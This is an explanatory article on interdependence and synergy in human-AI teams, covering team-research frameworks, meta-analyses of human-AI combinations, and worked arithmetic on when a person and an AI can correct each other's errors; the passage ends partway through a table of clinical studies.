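# Structural interdependence and collective capability in human-AI systems

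## What structural interdependence and collective capability mean

Structural interdependence, a term from research on work teams, refers to the features of a team's work and rewards that make each member's results depend on the others and that a designer can change. Collective capability is what the team can do as a whole. In human-AI systems, people and AI systems work on the same task. Some designers of these systems want the person and the AI to depend on each other and to be able to do together what neither can do alone. A capability is emergent if it comes from the members' interaction and none of them has it separately, and information theory offers some ways to test for this.

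Needing each other and doing better together are separate properties, and a system can have either without the other.

### Dependence in one direction and in two

When a hospital pharmacist uses an AI system to check prescriptions, the AI compares each new drug with everything else on the patient's record, which she could not do from memory in the time she has. She depends on the AI, but it does not depend on her, since it would produce the same list of warnings if she were absent.

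Now suppose that the record is incomplete, and that patients mention a herbal remedy at the counter, or a pill they stopped taking in March. Unless the pharmacist types this in, which changes the warnings, the AI checks the wrong list. The pharmacist relies on the AI's warnings and the AI now relies on what she enters, so the two are interdependent.

In *Coactive Design* (2014), the roboticists Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues define dependence as the lack of a capacity (knowledge, skill, ability or resources) that a party needs to do an activity competently alone. They define interdependence as the set of relationships that parties rely on to manage these dependencies in joint work. They think the dictionary definition, "mutual dependence", is too simple, partly because remedying one dependence tends to create another. A guide dog helps a blind person navigate, for example, but the person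 then has to direct the dog. Similarly, once the AI in the pharmacy does the checking, somebody has to keep the record accurate, a job that the design created.

Johnson and colleagues also distinguish hard from soft interdependence. Interdependence is hard when one party cannot do the work without the other, as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. It is soft when the work can go ahead without help, but help makes it faster or more reliable. Their example of soft interdependence is a robot from a 2001 thesis by Fong, which asked its operator questions as it drove ("Are these rocks?") and made the decision itself if no answer came in time. Their impression, drawn from practice rather than measurement, is that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft interdependence. This points to a practical difficulty, because a designer who removes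 a soft contribution may see no failure for a long while.

### Task interdependence and outcome interdependence

Organisational psychologists had used "interdependence" to mean many different things. *Structural interdependence in teams* (Courtright, Thurgood and colleagues, 2015) sorted these meanings into two types. Task interdependence means that each party needs the other's actions, information or resources to do its part, as when nurses work from one shared set of notes. Outcome interdependence means that what each party gains or loses depends on the joint result or on the other's success, as it does for salespeople who split a group bonus, even if they never speak.

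Both kinds of interdependence are structural in the sense that somebody can change them deliberately, as *Evaluating Interdependence in Workgroups*, by Griffin, Somaraju and colleagues, explains in its account of the framework. The word "structural" also distinguishes a team's design from its members' behaviour. *Working together*, ScienceForWork's plain-language summary of the research, separates a team designed to promote collaboration from teammates who actually act interdependently. For example, software can require a pharmacist to open every warning, but she may not read them.

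Courtright and colleagues tested their framework on 107 independent samples with 7,563 teams and found that the two kinds of interdependence relate to performance through different processes. Task interdependence works mainly through how well members plan and coordinate, and how strongly they believe the team can do the job. Outcome interdependence works mainly through relations between members, such as how they handle conflict and how attached they are to the group. On this account, a manager should change the workflow to improve coordination and change what the team earns as a group to improve cohesion.

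The routes are less well established than the definitions. In the master's thesis *Testing a New Model of Team Interdependence*, Ouslis (2018) tested the model on two data sets of engineering students' project teams. One of the model's four proposed routes held in one data set, and none held in the other. Two sets of student teams do not outweigh 107 samples, and Ouslis leaves open whether the model is at fault or the samples differ. Still, a designer should not count on the routes appearing in any particular team.

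This research is about teams of people, so applying the framework to AI raises a further problem. Task interdependence carries over fairly easily, since an AI system can lack information or access just as a colleague can. Outcome interdependence is harder to apply because an AI system receives no bonus. The nearest equivalent is probably the training reward, a number that the training procedure pushes the system to increase. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) treats human-agent teaming as a two-player game in which the players earn a task reward for reaching a goal, and points out that this reward contains no explicit measure of cooperation. One player could do all the work and the team would still earn the reward, so a shared reward can create outcome interdependence without task interdependence.

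### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal work

How much two parties need each other also depends on how work passes between them. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), James D. Thompson, a professor of business administration and sociology, described three patterns that people who design teams of AI agents still use.

In pooled interdependence, each party contributes independently, without passing work to the others, and the organisation adds up the contributions. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), a report on test environments, gives the example of workers in a call centre. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that each cut designated trees in different places. In the pharmacy, the AI would process routine repeat prescriptions while the pharmacist served people at the counter.

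In sequential interdependence, one party's output is the other's input, as on an assembly line. For example, an AI extracts the drug and dose from a scanned prescription, and a pharmacist uses that information to dispense the drug.

In reciprocal interdependence, each party's output comes back to it through the other. For example, the AI warns of a drug interaction, the pharmacist corrects the record and lowers the dose, and the AI checks the new dose against the corrected record. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026), which formally defines Thompson's types, requires both a loop in the graph of who depends on whom and at least one feedback path that can change which outcomes are open to another agent.

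Pooled work is only weakly interdependent. The total depends on everyone, but each member can do their part without the others, so the work is not task-interdependent.

The types of interdependence also differ in how much effort they take to coordinate. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists Thompson's claims that organisations coordinate through standard rules, schedules or mutual adjustment, and that they first place reciprocally interdependent positions next to each other to limit the effort of coordination. Rules suit pooled work, schedules suit sequential work, and reciprocal work needs continual mutual adjustment. A human-AI pair that passes work back and forth has to gain enough from the exchange to make up for the time it takes.

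Thompson's types rank interdependence without measuring it. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, complain that nobody can say from the ranking how much more interdependent one arrangement is than another, and they propose an index that runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (completely dependent). For each party they separate the outcomes that it controls by its own action (R), those that the other party controls outright (F), and those that depend on how the two actions match (B). Then

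dependence = (F² + B²) / (R² + F² + B²)

Victor and Blackburn's example is a sales manager and a credit manager who both decide on an order from an unknown customer. The sales manager's reward rises by 5 if the credit manager approves, whatever the sales manager does, so F is 5, R and B are 0, and the index is 1. The credit manager loses 4 by approving a doubtful debt and gains 2 if the two decisions agree. Victor and Blackburn print an index of 0.33 for the credit manager, but their formula gives 4/20, or 0.20; 0.33 is the result if the terms are not squared. With either figure, the two managers are interdependent, but very unequally. Interdependence does not require equal dependence, and a human-AI pair can be just as unequal.

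### Augmentation and synergy

None of this settles whether the pair does good work. For that one needs standalone baselines, meaning the performance of the human alone and of the AI alone on the same task, with comparable time and resources. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, define two comparisons. Augmentation means that the human with AI performs better than the human alone. Synergy means that the combination performs better than both the human alone and the AI alone; some authors call this strong complementarity. As formulas:

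augmentation = joint performance − human alone

synergy = joint performance − the better of human alone and AI alone

A result above zero means there is augmentation or synergy, depending on the formula. If lower numbers are better, as with errors or minutes, the sign flips. The better baseline is always at least as good as the human one, so synergy implies augmentation, but not the reverse. When the human outperforms the AI, the two formulas give the same number.

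Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the difference between augmentation and synergy. People had to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone they were right 55% of the time, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, and people who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69% of the time. Augmentation, the gain over people alone, was 14 percentage points, but synergy, the gain over the better of the two alone, was minus 4. Anyone who cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the AI alone.

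That last step needs some care because law, ethics or safety may rule out the AI acting alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues note. Augmentation is then the relevant comparison. The formula also measures only one outcome at a time, so a pair can score worse on accuracy but better on speed.

Complementarity refers to differences in knowledge, skill or errors that make synergy, a joint gain, possible. A pair can have a lot of complementarity and still fail to benefit from it. The result also depends a lot on the person, and researchers distinguish skill at the task from collaborative ability, which is a person's measured skill at getting good results with an AI.

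### Why interdependence and synergy come apart

Four versions of the pharmacy show every combination. The numbers are invented.

In one arrangement, the pharmacist and the AI each forecast next month's demand for a drug without seeing the other's figure, and the hospital orders the average. Neither needs the other to make a forecast. If she forecasts 90 boxes, the AI forecasts 114 and the true demand is 100, the average of 102 is closer than either forecast. One month does not prove that averaging helps, and over many months the gain lasts only if the two do not keep making the same mistakes.

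In another, a rule requires the pharmacist to sign every refill that the AI has approved. She cannot sign until the AI has made its list, and the medicine cannot leave until she signs. The process depends completely on both of them, but she signs everything, so the combined accuracy is the same as the AI's alone.

The conversation at the counter, in which the record is corrected and the dose rechecked, has both interdependence and synergy. If the two instead split the prescriptions evenly, there is neither, and the overall accuracy is midway between their individual accuracies, below that of the better party.

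| Arrangement | Does each need the other? | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two forecasts | No | 10 boxes off | 14 boxes off | 2 boxes off | +8 boxes |
| Compulsory signature | Yes | 80% right | 90% right | 90% right | 0 |
| Exchange at the counter | Yes | 80% right | 90% right | 95% right | +5 points |
| Pile split in half | No | 80% right | 90% right | 85% right | −5 points |

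Real results show the same separation. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) merged lists of possible diagnoses from several language models for 200 cases, and the merged lists were more accurate than those of single models. Merging favours plausible diagnoses because they tend to appear on several lists, while an invented one tends to appear on only one. Each model could make its list without the others. None of the lists came from people, but the mechanism does not depend on who or what produces them.

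The hotel-review experiment makes the opposite point, that the same structure of dependence can produce different results. The researchers also ran it with pictures of birds, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy. In classifying the birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Synergy was plus 9 points, compared with minus 4 for the reviews. The task differed, and with it how good the people were compared with the AI.

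This kind of evidence leaves out systems in which neither party can do the task alone. In these systems, which are the most interdependent of all, both baselines are at or near zero, so almost any joint success counts as synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their analysis does not include them because it needed studies with a measured score for each party alone. Their averages therefore describe tasks that each side could at least attempt by itself. In more than 95% of the systems they covered, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, which is a fairly weak form of interdependence.

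The compulsory signature suggests that interdependence is genuine only if each party's contribution changes the result and removing either party would mean losing something that can't easily be replaced. A pharmacist who signs everything meets neither condition. If she rightly refuses one refill in fifty, her contribution changes the result, but whether she can easily be replaced depends on the alternatives. A second AI model that caught the same errors for less money would end the interdependence, even if she worked as well as before. Organisations have a standing reason to look for such a substitute. One of Thompson's propositions, in Nickols's list, is that they keep alternatives open to limit others' power over them.

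The averaged forecast also meets both conditions, so they cannot define interdependence. They are useful for distinguishing real dependence from nominal dependence when the work already has to pass through both parties.

### Where the goal comes from

The American psychologist Licklider (1960) described this idea in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, before most of the technology existed. He began with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. He wanted people and computers to depend on each other in a similar way, and he distinguished this partnership from two existing arrangements. In the first, which he called the "mechanically extended man", a person supplies all the direction and the machine only extends his arm or eye. In the second, a system falls short of full automation, and people do whatever proved infeasible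 to automate. The pharmacist who signs everything would fit this second description, since the pharmacist helps the system more than it helps the pharmacist.

Until then, computers had only solved problems that somebody had already formulated. Licklider wanted them to help formulate problems too, and to take part in decisions quickly enough to matter. People would set goals, propose hypotheses and judge results, while machines would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and do the clerical work between decisions. His evidence was a diary of his own working hours, which showed that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and making figures comparable. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate.

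His text already mixes augmentation and synergy. In the summary, he predicts a partnership much more effective than "man alone", which is augmentation. A page later, he hopes for thinking that no human brain has ever done and data processing that no existing machine approaches, which is closer to synergy.

People who want interdependent human-AI systems today give three reasons, all of which have some basis in that essay. The most common is better results, which the average findings so far support only in part. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations outperformed humans alone by a standardised difference of 0.64, but fell short of whichever of the human or the AI did better alone by 0.23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report the same pattern for generative AI, with differences of 0.53 and minus 0.35.

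Another reason is that each side can catch the other's errors. Licklider imagined the computer finding flaws in a person's reasoning while the person judged what the computer contributed. An error is corrected only if the final decision is right because the other party was right. This can happen through discussion or through deferral, a rule under which the AI or the human hands a case to the other instead of deciding it. Both can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so they help only if they correct errors more often than they introduce them.

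The remaining reason concerns people more than performance. The argument is that if AI systems go on needing human contributions, people will keep a place in the work, and some influence over it, as the systems grow more capable. Licklider's view of symbiosis fits this argument poorly, because he thought of it as an interim arrangement. He expected machines eventually to outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he thought it best to concede them dominance in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would be able to do much military thinking by themselves by 1980. By his count, that left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he wrote that "the 15 may be 10 or 500." He gave no reason why machines should go on needing people after that, so anyone who wants the partnership to last has to find one.

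## How often human-AI combinations beat both parties alone

Past evidence suggests that designers who aim for synergy will miss it more often than not. The largest review so far is AutoAnalysis, an automated meta-analysis (a study that pools results from other studies) that Vaccaro and colleagues released in October 2026. It pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on experiments in which people worked with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The gain of 0.53 over people alone, mentioned earlier, is the average of all these effect sizes. The shortfall of 0.35 against the better party comes from only the 171 for which researchers also tested the AI alone.

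These figures are values of Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

The best count of how often human-AI combinations outperform both the human and the AI alone comes from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Among 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored on accuracy, the combination beat both in 140 (44%), including wins small enough to be luck. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) found that the combination beat both in three of seven clinical studies, though five of the seven used a simulated AI. That proportion is about the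 same, but seven studies prove little by themselves.

### How far to trust the averages

AI agents did nearly all the work in AutoAnalysis, following rules that Vaccaro and colleagues had registered in advance. The agents started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. They then followed citations to and from every paper they accepted, which brought the total to 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and 420 after reading the papers, from which they extracted average scores, standard deviations and numbers of participants. The system repeats the search on a schedule, so the figures will change.

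The checks covered only a small number of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check, and an agent from a different model family re-examined another 30 per stage. The agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. However, finding no errors in 30 papers is still consistent with errors in up to about one paper in ten, and models from different families can make the same mistakes.

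AutoAnalysis includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review takes time, so the newest models are probably under-represented. A more serious weakness is that only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. The augmentation and synergy figures therefore describe largely different sets of experiments, and researchers who test the AI alone may study different tasks than other researchers do.

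The results also vary widely. More than 90% of the variation in both measures reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average is a poor forecast for any one system. Average synergy still seems fairly reliably negative. Excluding the eight most unusual experiments raises it from minus 0.35 to minus 0.20, which is still clearly below zero. The augmentation figure may be somewhat inflated, because gains were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

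The older meta-analysis, by Vaccaro and colleagues, is a useful check on the newer one because the two share almost no studies. It covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 effect sizes and mostly non-generative AI. All the experiments also tested the AI alone, so its synergy estimate rests on more evidence than the newer estimate does. As noted above, the average effects were 0.64 for augmentation and minus 0.23 for synergy. The combinations also beat the weaker party by an average of 1.14, so the typical system performed between its two members and closer to the better one.

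In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues saw possible signs of progress because average synergy had risen from minus 0.56 in papers published in 2020 to plus 0.11 in those from 2023. The newer review's average of minus 0.35 does not continue that rise. The two reviews cover different tasks and AI systems, so this does not prove a decline, but it is not safe to assume that better models have solved the problem.

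### Conditions that favour augmentation and conditions that favour synergy

Both reviews looked for moderators, features of an experiment that are associated with larger or smaller effects. The table gives the 2024 results from Vaccaro and colleagues.

| Condition | Effect sizes | Augmentation (g) | Synergy (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stronger alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| Human stronger alone | 121 | 0.40 | +0.46 |
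| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | +0.19 |
| Work divided in advance | 4 | 0.16 | +0.22 |
| Work not divided in advance | 366 | 0.64 | −0.24 |
| AI explained its output | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| AI gave no explanation | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

The most important result is in the top two rows. When the AI was stronger, people gained more from its help, yet the combination did worse than the AI. When the person was stronger, the help was worth less and the combination beat both. (The two figures for a stronger human, which ought to match, differ slightly because of how the statistical model shares information between groups. Both come to 0.39 in a separate analysis.)

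Simple arithmetic explains much of this reversal. Suppose that the AI is better and the joint score lands a fraction k of the way from the human's score up to the AI's. Then

augmentation = k × gap

synergy = −(1 − k) × gap

In the hotel-review experiment, people with AI assistance closed 14 points of the 18-point gap, so k was about 0.78. With the same k, a gap twice as wide would double both the gain over people alone and the loss against the AI alone. Designers who look for tasks where AI assistance helps people most will therefore tend to pick those where human involvement lowers accuracy most.

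The arithmetic does not explain why synergy occurs when the human is stronger than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The clinical studies fit the pattern. In the four studies without synergy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. In the three with synergy, the clinicians were more accurate, though in one, on spinal X-rays, only by 79% to 78%. As models improve, humans will be stronger than the AI on fewer tasks, so designers cannot rely for long on a stronger human to produce synergy.

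Task type significantly affected synergy but not augmentation. In decision tasks, people chose among options or gave a number, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks give both parties more room to contribute, since a person can supply the idea for a picture while the AI fills in routine detail. However, the estimated gain of 0.19 for creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes, and the true gain could be zero.

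In AutoAnalysis, which covers only generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues again found greater augmentation when the AI was the stronger party. The AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, while in creation tasks the two performed about equally. Augmentation was also greater with explanations, which had made no difference to either outcome in 2024, and with participants who were not crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online).

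For synergy, Vaccaro and colleagues single out division of labour, which also went with greater augmentation. Results varied across the three experiments behind the 2024 figures. In one, physical therapists gave feedback on features of a patient's movement and an AI then made the assessment. The combination was 93% accurate, against 75% for therapists and 87% for the AI. In another, an AI classified images when its confidence exceeded its estimate of a person's, and passed the rest to people. Accuracy was 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI. In the third, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the edited versions scored 5.5 out of 7, against 5.8 for summaries people wrote unaided.

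None of these comparisons shows cause and effect, because the experiments that divided the work may also have had better interfaces or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many moderators in 2026 without correcting for the number of tests, so their result linking division of labour to synergy (p = 0.031) could be due to chance. The result is a good reason to try dividing the work, but only weak evidence that doing so will succeed.

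### A stock-ordering game and a kidney clinic

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of synergy. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a product, earned money on sales and paid to store what was left over. Demand shifted and some deliveries never arrived. For each order, players in one version saw only the amount suggested by a standard ordering algorithm. In another version, they also saw the recommendation and reasoning of a language model that had considered the algorithm's suggestion. Players made the final decision in both.

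On a normalised profit scale, players with only the algorithm scored 0.466, the language model without a player scored 0.482, and players with the language model scored 0.534, about 10% more than the language model alone. Part of the gain came from players correcting for lost deliveries. The algorithm kept counting these as stock in transit and so ordered too little. The language model sometimes failed to detect the problem, and players then ordered more.

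How the work was divided mattered as much as who took part. In a third version, the language model placed the orders and players could only offer guidance every four periods. The score fell to 0.464, slightly below the model's score without guidance.

The "human alone" in this experiment, however, had an algorithm's help, so an unaided player's performance is unknown. An average can also show synergy when no individual does. Suppose one player scores 40 alone, another scores 60 and the AI scores 50. If the weaker player copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 50 and 60. Their average of 55 beats the human average and the AI, both at 50, although neither player beat the better of their own solo score and the AI's. Baek and colleagues tested for this. The average gain for individuals was clear for only one of the three products, but they estimate that at least 30% to 60% of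 players, depending on the product, beat both their own solo level and the AI's.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) found augmentation without synergy in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. They gave difficult written kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them nephrologists. One group worked without AI. The other answered first, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise. The right diagnosis was among the top three answers in 37.2% of cases without AI, 57.5% with AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Augmentation was therefore about 20 percentage points and synergy about minus 20.

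The clinicians' losses came almost entirely from not taking good advice. In 178 cases the clinician was wrong and GPT-5 was right, and the clinician switched in only 85 of them. Just one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

Augmentation can fail too. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be involved. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), given the full text, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who mostly used internet search or their own knowledge. The models are now old, but a relevant condition came up in at least roughly two-thirds of the conversations, so much of the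 loss occurred after the model had supplied a useful answer.

### Whether the test is too strict

Many researchers and managers would object that beating the better party is the wrong standard. It is usually based on accuracy alone, but organisations also care about cost, speed and who answers for a mistake. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats the test as pass or fail, so a team that misses by one point gets the same result as one that misses by forty, however much time it saved.

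The objection is stronger when some errors are rare but serious. In an invented example of 1,000 cases, the AI alone makes 50 errors, 5 of them serious. With a person checking, the pair makes 60 errors, 1 of them serious. If an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and a serious one does 20, the AI's errors do 145 units of harm and the pair's do 79. The pair is less accurate but still the better choice, as long as the person's time is worth less than the 66 units of harm avoided.

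The standard also assumes that a designer knows which party is better. Researchers learn this by scoring both, but a manager often has to choose beforehand. Across the hotel-review and bird experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone averaged 68%, the AI alone averaged 73% and the combination averaged 79.5%. A manager who correctly picked the better party for each task would have averaged 77%. Using the combination for both tasks was therefore the best policy, although it did not beat the better party on one of them.

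These arguments support measuring more than accuracy and looking at more than one task, but they don't justify leaving out the comparison with the AI alone. The calculation with grave errors has to include the consequences of the AI's own errors, and when consequences are the measure, the pair passes the same test that it failed on accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that include time, money and the consequences of different errors. Uncertainty about which party is better is a reason to test both.

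A trial needs an AI-alone arm to show whether the human added anything. In the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, clinicians were 37.2% accurate alone and 57.5% accurate with AI, while the AI alone was 77.1% accurate. The clinicians' part in the final answer therefore lowered accuracy on those written cases. Without the AI-alone result, the trial would have looked like a success for collaboration.

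That comparison has its own limits, because "AI alone" is sometimes not a usable option. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models alone received full scenarios written by doctors, whereas a person who falls ill at home has to describe their own symptoms. The 94.9% figure helps identify what went wrong in the conversations, but it doesn't predict how a model would do without a patient to talk to.

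In other settings, such as clinical care, an AI-alone arm would be unacceptable, and the useful question is whether the tool helps clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers worked with or without a language model. The trial found no clear benefit over 14 days of follow-up. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

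A researcher can often still run the model on stored cases without putting patients at risk. This usually takes little extra work once a study has its cases and a way of scoring them. Bentegeac and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same cases as the clinicians, and Baek and colleagues ran their model 100 times on each product. Creative work takes more work to test, since somebody has to rate the extra output. Even so, 397 of the 451 experiments in AutoAnalysis have no result for the AI alone. A designer cannot tell from their gains over unaided people whether the person should stay involved in the decision.

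## When two fallible judges can do better together

Before building a joint system, a designer can find out how much there is to gain from one by having the person and the AI separately judge the same past cases with known answers. Their average scores are not enough, because two judges who are each right 80% of the time may fail on the same cases or on different ones, and they can correct each other only where their errors differ.

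### Four kinds of case

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The person is right on 800 and the AI on 850. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the person is. Both are then right on 680 cases (80% of 850), only the person is right on 120, only the AI is right on 170, and both are wrong on 30.

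If the pair keeps every answer on which the two agree, only the 290 disagreements remain to be settled. Let p be the share of the 120 "only human right" cases that the pair settles for the human, and q the share of the 170 "only AI right" cases that it settles for the AI. Then

pair's right answers = 680 + 120p + 170q

The AI alone gets 680 + 170, so the pair beats it only if

120p > 170(1 − q)

The left side counts the AI errors that the person corrects, and the right side counts the correct AI answers that the pair discards. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, the pair corrects 72 errors and discards 34 correct answers. It gets 888 cases right, 38 more than the AI alone.

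Settling disagreements by tossing a coin makes p and q both 0.5 and gives a score of 825, halfway between the two parties' scores. More generally, whenever p and q add up to 1, the pair sides with the person equally often whether the person is right or wrong, so its score is a weighted average of the two separate scores. To beat both parties, a pair must tell good answers from bad ones better than chance.

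Augmentation requires no such skill. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person whose AI is more accurate than they are can improve just by always following it. Here that would raise the person's score from 800 to 850, with p at 0 and q at 1.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the standard formulas for measuring both shares, in which p is "relative self-reliance" and q is "relative AI reliance". Ideally, both would equal 1. Measuring them requires the person to answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards.

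### How overlap and accuracy change the result

The next table keeps the person at 80%, p at 0.6 and q at 0.8. The last column gives the score of a perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either party has it.

| | Both right | Only human right | Only AI right | Both wrong | Pair | Pair minus AI | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% AI, independent errors | 680 | 120 | 170 | 30 | 888 | +38 | 970 |
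| 85% AI, overlapping errors | 770 | 30 | 80 | 120 | 852 | +2 | 880 |
| 95% AI, independent errors | 760 | 40 | 190 | 10 | 936 | −14 | 990 |

In the middle row, almost all of the gain disappears even though neither party has become less accurate. They fail together more often, which leaves fewer errors that one could correct for the other.

The 95% AI fails for a different reason. The perfect selector would score higher here than in the other rows, but the person has only 40 chances to correct the AI and 190 chances to overrule it wrongly. Dividing the earlier inequality through gives a simple hurdle:

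p / (1 − q) > only AI right / only human right

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, the left side is 3, which clears the hurdle in the top row (about 1.4) and the middle row (2.7) but not the bottom row (4.75). If the AI were 99% accurate with independent errors, the hurdle would be nearly 25, and a person with the same p would have to accept about 98% of the AI's correct answers to clear it. So a person whose judgement has not changed can go from helping to harming just because the AI improves.

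The most accurate AI may therefore also not be the best partner. An AI that is 82% accurate and makes independent errors would bring this pair to about 874, compared with 852 for the 85% accurate AI with overlapping errors.

A designer can fill in the four counts from a sample of cases before building anything, but can only guess at p and q. At that stage, it is useful to ask whether anyone could plausibly clear the hurdle. The sample has to be fairly large because the answer depends on the smallest counts. In 100 cases with the 95% AI, the expected number of "only human right" cases is four, but the actual number could easily be two or six.

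### Room for a gain in real data

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) fills in this table for 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in checking AI systems, such as whether a model is lying or whether its plan is unsafe. The human answer was the most common one among three raters, and the AI was Anthropic's Sonnet. Per 1,000 questions, both were right on 498, only the raters were right on 127, only Sonnet was right on 155, and both were wrong on 220. The raters scored 62.5%, Sonnet scored 65.3%, and a perfect selector would have scored 78.0%.

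The hurdle here is only about 1.2, and a pair with p = 0.6 and q = 0.8 would score about 70%. But the sample is favourable, because Shi and colleagues wanted tasks with room for improvement and so kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%.

They then tried to achieve this gain with automatic rules that chose between the two answers, mostly based on confidence. For each of 260 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure, they used the rule that did best on the test questions, which biases the result upward. The rules still averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single party, partly because confidence was a weak guide to which answer was right. For a right and a wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the right one 73% of the time. Agreement among the raters was higher for the right one 64% of the time, and chance would give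 50%.

The counts can also change once people see the AI's work. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted raters were right 36.7% of the time, but raters who chose from three candidate answers from Sonnet were right only 20.6% of the time. "Only human right" cases thus fell from 127 to about 71 per 1,000. Overall human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so a designer who tracked only that figure would have missed the loss. The comparison is observational, so something besides the assistance may explain part of the drop. Still, a table built from people and the AI working separately probably overstates how often people could correct the AI in any system that shows them its answer first.

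### Reliance patterns and the conditions for synergy

Researchers can also apply the case table to finished decisions. Campagner and colleagues code each case by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). This gives eight "reliance patterns". In pattern 101, for example, the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right.

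They define two conditions in these terms:

human correction: cases of 101 outnumber cases of 010

algorithmic correction: cases of 011 outnumber cases of 100

Human correction means that when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is more often right than wrong. In the worked example, pattern 101 covers 120p cases and pattern 010 covers 170(1 − q), so human correction requires 120p > 170(1 − q), which is also the condition for beating the AI. Algorithmic correction is likewise equivalent to the condition for beating the human.

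Campagner and colleagues prove that, when the pair never abandons an answer both parties agree on, synergy occurs if and only if human correction and algorithmic correction both hold. When the AI is more accurate, human correction is enough because it implies algorithmic correction. When the human is more accurate, algorithmic correction is enough.

Real people do sometimes abandon a shared answer. They may spoil a case that both had right (110) or rescue one that both had wrong (001). The general condition for synergy is then that

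101 − 010 > 110 − 001

011 − 100 > 110 − 001

These results need no assumptions about how people think or how the AI works, but as a result they are close to bookkeeping. The upper inequality is what remains after subtracting the AI's right answers from the pair's and cancelling what the two have in common. The results cannot be used to predict whether a new system will achieve synergy, because nobody has the counts until people have used it. They are useful for finding out where a gain was lost.

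They also separate synergy from *appropriate reliance*, which many designers treat as equivalent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Campagner and colleagues formalise it as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, each more than half the time (p and q both above 0.5). The pair with the 95% AI meets that standard, at 0.6 and 0.8, but still does worse than the AI alone.

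### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to the seven clinical studies mentioned earlier. In all of them, clinicians answered first, then saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The values of p and q below follow from the published counts.

| Study | Human first answer | AI | Final decision | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 0.91 | 0.16 |
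| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 0.85 | 0.34 |
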